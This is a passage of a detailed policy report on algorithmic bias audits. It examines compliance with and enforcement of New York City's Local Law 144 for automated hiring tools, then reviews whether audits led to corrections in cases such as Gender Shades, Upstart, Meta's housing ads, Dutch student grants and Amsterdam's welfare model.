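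Trade secrets are a weaker reason for hiding the ratios themselves, because readers can't work out the model's code or how it weighs a candidate's experience from an impact ratio of 0.74 for one job. Auditors need more access than the public, and Gerchick and colleagues cite a proposal for companies to let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's internal parameters.

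Both concerns are about what the public sees, so a regulator could still receive more detail. An employer could publish pooled ratios and file the results for each job confidentially with the city. Officials could then look for gaps that don't show in the public figures, if they had the staff and legal power.

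## Checking that required audits are done

Outsiders can at least check the arithmetic in an employer's audit if they find one, but when they can't, they usually have no way to tell whether the employer has broken the law.

### What an outsider can check

Suppose the applicant for the data analyst's job suspects that the company should have published an audit. She could check in four steps:

1. Look for the notice telling applicants that the employer uses an automated tool.
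2. Look for the audit summary on the employer's website.
3. Check that the audit is less than a year old and that the summary contains everything the law requires.
4. Establish whether the law covers the tool.

The first three steps mostly take patience, although an employer may send the notice by email or post instead of putting it online. The fourth step requires information from inside the company. The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrules the other factors. She can't tell from a rejection email whether the score was used this way, and she may not even know that software scored her.

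An out-of-date audit leaves her with the same problem, because the employer may have stopped using the tool or may now give its score too little weight for the law to apply.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues tried the first two steps on a large scale. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and the rest came from a pilot study and a ranking of internship providers.

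The 155 students who did the searching had an hour's training. They looked through each employer's website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, and saved anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then checked what they had saved. These were the results:

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
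| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both an audit and a notice that met the law's requirements as the researchers understood them. Two others posted a notice without a satisfactory audit. These two are probably the most suspicious cases in the study, because an employer that posts a notice has more or less accepted that the law applies to it.

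The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The count of audits is better evidence, since employers must post audits publicly, but the students missed some. The researchers arranged for Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, to email the employers, and two of the 26 that replied supplied audits the students hadn't found. The sample is also weighted towards professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

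Other searches also had trouble finding audits. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the Cybersecurity Law Report had found five companies' results by mid-September 2023, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues' pilot study, done a month after enforcement began, had already found audits from 14 employers.

### Null compliance

People outside a company cannot tell whether it skipped a required audit or lawfully decided that none was needed. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and they reject the conclusion that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The term describes only what the public knows about an employer, which is still either obeying the law or breaking it.

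They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have emailed its notice to applicants. It may have posted the documents somewhere hard to find. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an audit it has already paid for. In each of the last three cases, an employer already using a covered tool would be breaking the law, but its website could look the same as that of an employer with no tool.

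The researchers therefore couldn't calculate a compliance rate. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits. The compliance rate would be at most 70% if 20 of the 267 used covered tools, but at most 7% if 200 did. Some of the 14 may not have needed an audit, because some employers publish one as a precaution. One employer in the study posted its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

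Much depends on employers' own judgement. Of the 26 employers that replied by email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and an outsider had no way to check. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen to comply by not using them for jobs in New York City.

Journalists and critics have often concluded from the small number of published audits that compliance is low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that 25 companies had posted audits, according to a crowd-sourced list, and that two had later removed them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told the news service that this probably meant compliance was low. Employers use such software widely, so she may well be right, but a count of published audits can't prove it.

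Wright and colleagues would solve much of the problem by changing the definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer said it used the result. An outsider would then need to know only that the employer had such a system. A smaller change would keep the definition but require every employer that uses scoring software to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it is exempt. Some of those statements would be wrong, but officials could check them.

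### The state's audit of the city agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

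Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received two in those two years. The department had told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received none, so both probably arrived in the last nine months or so of the period.

The state's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the results of 12 calls:

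- three went to the right place
- eight went to the state's Department of Labor
- one ended with advice to complain to the employer

With only twelve calls, the true share that would reach the department could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. But lost calls probably don't explain why there were so few complaints. If a quarter of complaints got through and the department received two, people made only about eight. A more likely explanation is that applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the employer needed an audit.

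The auditors also repeated some of the department's own work. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

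The 17 are only possible violations, and one company may account for several. Still, the department's figure of one problem among 32 companies is implausibly low. Most of the audits published by late 2024 lacked the required date of first use, so a reviewer with a simple checklist should have found more. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

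The comparison also reveals little about null compliance. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so the group excluded employers that had published nothing. To look for those employers, the state's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be selling or using these tools. The department didn't routinely follow up such leads or track when employers' yearly audits were due.

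The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives two complaints and reviews only companies with published audits would be unlikely to find such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to explain how to file a complaint, train staff, track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and seek technical advice when reviewing audits. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might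 review some.

The steps the department promised to take should improve its checks on published audits. The two it refused to take matter more for employers that publish nothing, since applicants are unlikely to complain about those employers.

### Enforcement under the new commissioner

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since appointed a new commissioner for the department, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) warned companies to reassess their compliance. By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A shortage of resources is therefore a weaker excuse than it was in 2025.

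The department has been active in related areas. In February it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them, according to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). In September the city won $131.5 million from DoorDash for the company's delivery workers, a record according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

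As far as is known, neither action was a Local Law 144 case, but the February one shows that the department can contact a whole industry without waiting for hundreds of complaints. The law applies to employment agencies as well as employers, but Wright and colleagues found no audits from any agency. The department could ask the same 270 businesses whether they use scoring software.

There was no known penalty under Local Law 144 by December 2026, but the department may have resolved cases without publicity. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools.

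Sources disagree about what the department can do without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives it no power to start investigations or demand records. Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale, which mainly discusses the city's consumer protection law, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the commissioner can also issue them under Local Law 144, officials could demand the records that outsiders lack, such as the cut-off score and the weight a recruiter gives it. They could then settle individual cases of null compliance without a change in the definition.

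The rules don't appear to have changed since 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, but keeps the existing definition of a covered tool. A council bill introduced in May would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department, with an online complaints portal. According to Hoodline, the office could recommend enforcement but couldn't impose penalties. The portal would prevent some complaints from getting lost, but applicants would still have to find out that they had grounds to complain.

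### Why an employer might risk a fine

Fines under the law range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define a violation, which could mean one tool, one applicant or one job listing. They put the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation.

A fine for failing to publish an audit may give an employer little reason to reveal a poor result. Suppose an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.65 for one group. The employer's lawyers think publishing it would add ten percentage points to the chance of a discrimination suit costing $2 million, an expected cost of $200,000. If the chance of a full year's maximum fine is 2%, the expected fine for withholding the audit is about $11,000. An employer that cared only about money would withhold it unless the chance of that fine was above about 37%.

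If every ratio were above 0.95 and publishing added only $2,000 in expected legal costs, the same employer would publish. If many employers reasoned this way, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and the law's penalties would do little to correct that impression.

This argument uses invented figures, so it is not a finding. Wright and colleagues say that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, but one of their examples is weak. The company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, which was less than the maximum fine for a year. The argument therefore depends heavily on how unlikely the fine is. Publishing an audit may also have become less risky since the federal government turned against disparate-impact claims, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

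One remedy would be a safe harbour rule that protects employers from liability based on what they publish. Employers would have less reason to hide a poor result, but a rejected applicant could lose useful evidence. Another remedy would be to require auditors to send the city a copy of every audit they complete. Officials could compare those copies with the audits on employers' websites to see how many results employers withhold and whether the withheld results are worse than the published ones.

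## Getting a biased system corrected

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to fix its tool, whatever impact ratios the audit finds. Officials can fine an employer that skips the audit, but an employer that publishes one can keep using the same tool. Most of the evidence on whether audits lead to repairs comes from other fields: face analysis, lending, advertising and public benefits.

### What would prove a correction

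Suppose an audit of the tool that rejected the data analyst finds an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. A year later the ratio is 0.85, and the vendor says it fixed the problem because of the audit. To check this, an outsider would need:

1. a finding that gives the size of the gap and the version of the tool
2. a documented change that the vendor made after the finding
3. a re-test by the same measure
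4. a comparison that rules out improvement that would have come anyway

A tool's selection ratios can rise even if nobody has corrected the tool. Suppose a perfectly fair tool screens applicants for 100 jobs. Each job attracts 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects about half of them. By chance, women's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times men's in about six of the jobs. The next year, the ratio will be back above 0.8 in most of those six, so any fix the vendor had made in the meantime would seem to have worked.

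Products also change for reasons unrelated to audits. In the name test by Gao and colleagues, only the oldest model favoured white names. An auditor who had criticised that model and then tested a newer one could easily have taken credit for the difference.

Running the old and new versions on the same applications would show whether a change narrowed the gap. To tell whether the audit caused the change, the outsider would also need to measure a similar, unaudited product before and after the audit.

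Companies often announce that they have accepted an auditor's recommendations, but at that point they have only promised to make changes. Those changes, once made, may still not reduce the gap the audit found.

### Repairs and how they fail

A vendor can retrain its model on more examples from the group it serves badly. This helps when the model makes mistakes because the training data included too few of them, as with transcription software trained on hardly any recordings of deaf speakers. It does little good if the new examples have the same faulty labels as the old ones, for instance if a model was trained on managers' biased ratings and the vendor adds more ratings by the same managers.

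Dropping an input is easier, but the remaining inputs may contain much of the same information. The online lending platform Upstart used to group applicants' colleges by students' average scores on the SAT and ACT admissions tests. It stopped using those scores and grouped colleges by graduates' average income instead, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the company.

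Graduates' incomes can also differ by race, so Upstart adjusted the figures for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

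An employer can also lower the cut-off. In an earlier example, this raised the women's ratio from 0.60 to 0.80, but it also raised the number of people to consider from 32 to 90. If recruiters still interview the highest scorers first, the women may be no better off. The employer can't lower the cut-off for women alone, because Title VII forbids different cut-offs by sex or race.

In a more ambitious repair, the vendor searches for a less discriminatory model by training many versions and looking for one that is about as accurate as the current model but has a smaller gap. The new model may create a gap for another group or predict less accurately for some group. Relman Colfax would reject a model that did either to a meaningful extent. An improvement on test data may also fail to carry over to real applicants. Pymetrics searched for fair models before release, but Bommasani and colleagues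 still found adverse impact in some jobs.

Withdrawing the system ends its mistakes, but the staff who take over its decisions may be just as biased. Unless someone measured bias in staff decisions before the system was introduced, nobody can tell whether withdrawing it made things fairer.

### Face-analysis products, 2017 to 2018

An early attempt to measure an audit's effect concerned software that guessed people's sex from photographs. In 2017 the Gender Shades study tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. The photographs showed members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by sex and skin tone. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

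The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three products again on the same photographs and added two products that Gender Shades had not covered, from Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | In the 2017 audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
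|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, the error rates for this group were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, two companies which the audit had not covered.

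The Gender Shades case has a finding, a documented change and a re-test by the same measure. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because nobody had run this test on their products in 2017. Those products may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't compare rates of improvement. Buolamwini had also led the original audit, so the re-test was not by a disinterested outsider. Still, gaps as large as Microsoft's and Megvii's rarely close so quickly by themselves, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they released their updates.

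The re-test has to use the same measure as the original audit, as IBM's figures show. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had counted every answer.

The repairs were also narrow. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For some algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common with Asian and African American faces than with white ones. In one attempt to improve its data, IBM also created a new problem by collecting photographs from Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition data set.

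### Upstart and the model it didn't have to adopt

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged borrowers more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm and two technical partners published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

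The auditors found no evidence that any single input in Upstart's model was a close stand-in for race or sex. But they found a gap in loan approvals for Black applicants large enough to call for a less discriminatory model, and they identified one that would probably have worked. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

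Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished analysing the alternative. Relman Colfax therefore couldn't recommend swapping one model for the other, and instead recommended a procedure for future updates. A company that updates its model often can, without meaning to, keep replacing the version its auditor is still analysing.

Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations. It now tests for adverse impact before every model update and looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio is below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant. That threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. It also limited some inputs that might reveal that an applicant was 62 or older.

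The company declined the recommendation on how accurate an alternative has to be. Suppose its current model has an accuracy score of 0.800, but because the data are limited, its true score could be anywhere from 0.790 to 0.810. The monitor would accept an alternative that scores 0.795 and approves more Black applicants, because 0.795 is within that range.

Upstart compares the two models directly on the same borrowers, so the difference in their accuracy may be much more certain than either model's score. If the alternative is less accurate by 0.005, give or take 0.002, Upstart would reject it.

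Upstart's method is better for telling whether one model is less accurate than another. But the legal question is whether the alternative would reasonably meet the company's needs, and a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax notes that some lenders tolerate a certain loss of accuracy before rebuilding a model, and accept the same loss in a fairer alternative. It concedes that a court might side with Upstart.

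This disagreement could decide whether the other changes have any effect. Developers tune the current model for accuracy, so alternatives are usually at least slightly less accurate. Relman Colfax warns that if a company accepts no loss of accuracy, it will rarely adopt a fairer model, and even an elaborate testing procedure could become "window-dressing".

Upstart says its own approach can reduce gaps substantially and that it has a new technique for finding fairer models, but the monitor validated neither claim. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the technique for these gaps only when a ratio was below 0.80, although it had accepted 0.90 as the threshold for starting to look.

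The final report documents many changes in how Upstart tests its models, but it has no new approval figures for Black applicants, and there is no public re-test to show whether more of them got loans.

### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its software discriminated in deciding who saw housing ads. The two sides settled within days. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the law allowed, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. When an ad reaches too few people in one group, the system adjusts the bids Meta places for the advertiser so that the ad is more likely to appear to people in that group.

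The settlement required Meta to keep "variance" low for an agreed share of its housing ads. Variance is roughly the smallest share of an ad's appearances that would have to move between groups to match the audience eligible to see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of an ad's appearances are to men and 60% are to women, the variance is 10%. The calculation weights eligible people by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days.

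The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. These are the figures for ads that appeared more than 1,000 times between May and August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Measure | Required share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
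| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse had also verified that Meta met its targets in the four earlier checks, the first of which covered January to April 2023.

Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures and found no differences. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the data were right, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It could test the method only on artificial data it had made itself. Meta had proposed Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented.

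Oversight was due to continue until 27 June 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But the US Department of Justice's page on the case lists only five reports, the last of which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Five more four-month periods had passed by the end of April 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone checked them.

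Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They bought 36 pairs of identical ads. In each pair, they switched the system on for one ad by declaring it a housing ad. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

The researchers couldn't see the baseline Meta uses, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads run with the system on. This is a weakness in the design because it makes those ads look close to the baseline almost automatically. But the change is visible without any baseline. An ad for a hair product went to Black users 60–65% of the time without the system and about 43–44% of the time with it. Both ads ran in the same period, so improvement that would have happened anyway can't explain the difference.

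The same test had a worse result for employment and credit ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to these ads, but no settlement required it to meet the targets for them. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was still Black, and variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad with three audiences, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

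Even for housing ads, the improvement had drawbacks. Ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both of the groups compared saw it less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, meaning that the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. When they divided an ad's budget between groups instead, the ad reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's system.

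The researchers also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts how many times an ad appears rather than how many people see it, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all appearances. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race without correcting the ads that people see most. The researchers don't say that Meta has done this, but Guidehouse's published checks wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

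### Dutch student grants

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents receive about €200 more a month in grant money. DUO, the agency that pays the grant, used an algorithm to decide which students to suspect of lying about where they lived. According to DataGuidance, a legal news service, the Dutch data protection authority found that students had higher risk scores if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. DUO had chosen these factors from "experience and common sense", without an objective justification. Between 2013 and 2022, DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students.

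The algorithm treated groups differently even without data on anyone's background. In 2023 journalists reported that students from migrant families were accused unusually often. The education minister suspended the algorithm and commissioned an investigation by PwC, which found indirect discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). PwC had no precise data on students' backgrounds. When the national statistics office later gave some to the foundation Algorithm Audit, the disparity was somewhat worse than expected, the university newspaper Ad Valvas reported.

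The government apologised and set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people whom DUO had fined or ordered to return their grants, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. In 2026 it budgeted another €80 million to compensate students for the checks and home visits themselves, with up to €2,000 for each student, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

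Some of that money will go to people who did cheat. The minister accepted this because the discrimination meant DUO had obtained the evidence against them unlawfully, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. The government is also looking at trial checks from 2009 to 2012, which may have wrongly affected about 1,000 students. It has poor records of who they were, so they must come forward themselves.

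The journalists' reporting clearly led to the algorithm being stopped, and that change is documented. It doesn't show that later checks were fair, because that would require measuring again whom DUO investigates. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls for strict regulation of all such profiling, not just repairs to this system.

The compensation helped people whom the old system had already harmed, which correcting a model can't do. If a vendor fixed the tool that rejected the data analyst, the next applicant might benefit, but the analyst would still have missed her interview.

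### Amsterdam's welfare model

From 2021 Amsterdam worked on Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of information to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. The city tested the model for bias before relying on it, and revised it when early tests showed bias. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register before the trial, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age and nationality, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

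The city then tried the revised model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to a summary of the case by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model also wasn't effective in the trial. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw learned much of this from several versions of the model and data on its results, which the city released after a public records request.

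Amsterdam found bias in its model and documented a change to correct it. The revised model passed its tests, but a later re-test showed that the repair had failed. An audit that stopped after the first tests would have counted the repair as a success.

Few public bodies examine their systems for bias as closely as Amsterdam did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, it left decisions to its existing process, which the city itself had described as less equal than the model.

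### Recommendations accepted in Britain

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, with the companies' consent, and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the National Law Review. *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024), by the law firm BCLP, reports that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics.

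The ICO (2024) announced that the companies had accepted or partially accepted every recommendation, and its headline credited the intervention with "better data protection for job seekers". That may be true, but the figures count only what the companies agreed to do. "Partially accepted" could also cover anything from a small change of wording to rejecting the main point. Upstart, for example, adopted nearly everything its monitor recommended but declined the part most likely to change who got a loan.

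Many of the ICO's recommendations would be easy to verify. For example, an inspector could check in a few minutes whether a recruiter can still filter applicants by ethnicity. Checking whether a tool has become more accurate for each group would require a new test on the same kind of data as before, and the regulator had found that some companies weren't testing accuracy adequately.

### Hiring tools and Local Law 144

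HireVue made one of the better-documented repairs in skill inference when it closed the gap in how often its software set aside candidates' videos for human scoring. But the auditor, ORCAA, relied on HireVue's account of its repairs, and it is still unclear whether the repairs led to more interviews for minority candidates.

New York's yearly audits seldom prove that a biased system was corrected, even though they repeat the same calculation on the same tools. In the audits of Eightfold's matching model, white women's impact ratio rose from 0.830 in 2023 to at least 0.907 in 2025. The two audits used different methods, and neither summary describes a repair, so the rise is not proof of a correction.

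Gerchick and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared audits from 2023 and 2024. None of the studies of published audits described earlier follows a tool from a low ratio through a repair to a re-test.

There is also no good public evidence on whether pymetrics' models have improved since the period that Bommasani and colleagues studied. The 2025 audit that Standard Chartered posted for its applicants doesn't settle the question, because it pools its ratios across jobs. A proper re-test would calculate them separately for each job, as the earlier study did.

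Vendors have more often responded publicly to criticism by defending their product than by describing a fix. HireVue defended its account of ORCAA's audit, and Talenteria replied to Privacy International that human reviewers also vary. Both replies had some merit, but neither would help an applicant find out whether the scores had become fairer.

*Outsider Oversight*, a paper on independent audits, links outside audits to lawsuits, suspensions and the recall or radical redesign of algorithms. *Access Denied* (2025), which argues for giving auditors more data, cites researchers who worked with a hospital to find and correct racial discrimination in a model that assigned patients to health programmes. These examples show that audits can work, but not how often, because an audit that changes nothing is much less likely to become an example.

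### When companies and agencies made changes

The cases differ in how much publicity there was, whether anyone had a duty to make changes, how often someone measured the results, and who could withdraw the system:

| Case | Publicity | Duty to change | Measurement after the finding | Who could withdraw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Companies named in the press | None | One re-test | The companies | Much smaller gaps |
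| Upstart | Four public reports | None to adopt every recommendation | No new approval figures in the final report | Upstart | New testing procedures |
| Meta housing ads | Lawsuit and public reports | Targets under a court settlement | Every four months, public until 2024 | Meta | More even delivery, but fewer people reached |
| Dutch student grants | Press investigation | Ministerial decision | Official statistics on past checks | Education minister | Algorithm stopped, compensation |
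| Amsterdam | Public register and released records | None | Live trial | The city | Repair failed, system abandoned |
| UK recruitment tools | Regulator's report | Companies took part by consent | No figures in the announcement | The companies | Recommendations accepted |

Publicity seems to have been enough to get the face-analysis companies to fix their systems, but the fixes also reduced overall errors along with the gaps between groups, so the companies could expect to gain customers. Upstart was the subject of public reports too, and it resisted the one recommendation that it thought would make its predictions less accurate. Employers audited under Local Law 144 face less publicity than Upstart or the face-analysis companies did, because few people find the audits.

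The clearest evidence that binding targets work comes from a comparison within Meta. It used the same kind of system for housing ads, where it had agreed to targets, and for employment and credit ads, where it hadn't. In the outside test, variance was below 10% only for the housing ads. The targets also seem to have shaped what Meta did, since they covered how evenly ads appeared but not how many people saw them, and the ads reached fewer people.

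Repeated measurement mattered most in Amsterdam, where it showed that a repair had worked only in testing. But measurement leads to a correction only if someone is willing to act on the result. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check without a court order or a customer's permission, and the Dutch education minister could stop DUO's algorithm while PwC was still investigating it.

Employers in New York have the same power, because any of them can stop using a tool at any time. But they have little reason to do so while an audit with a poor result satisfies the law and carries no consequence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of DNA-analysis software, warns that an inadequate audit can lend credibility to a faulty system, which it calls "audit washing". A vendor with a low ratio could avoid suspicion of audit washing at fairly little expense by running the old and new versions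 of its tool on the same applications and publishing both sets of results.
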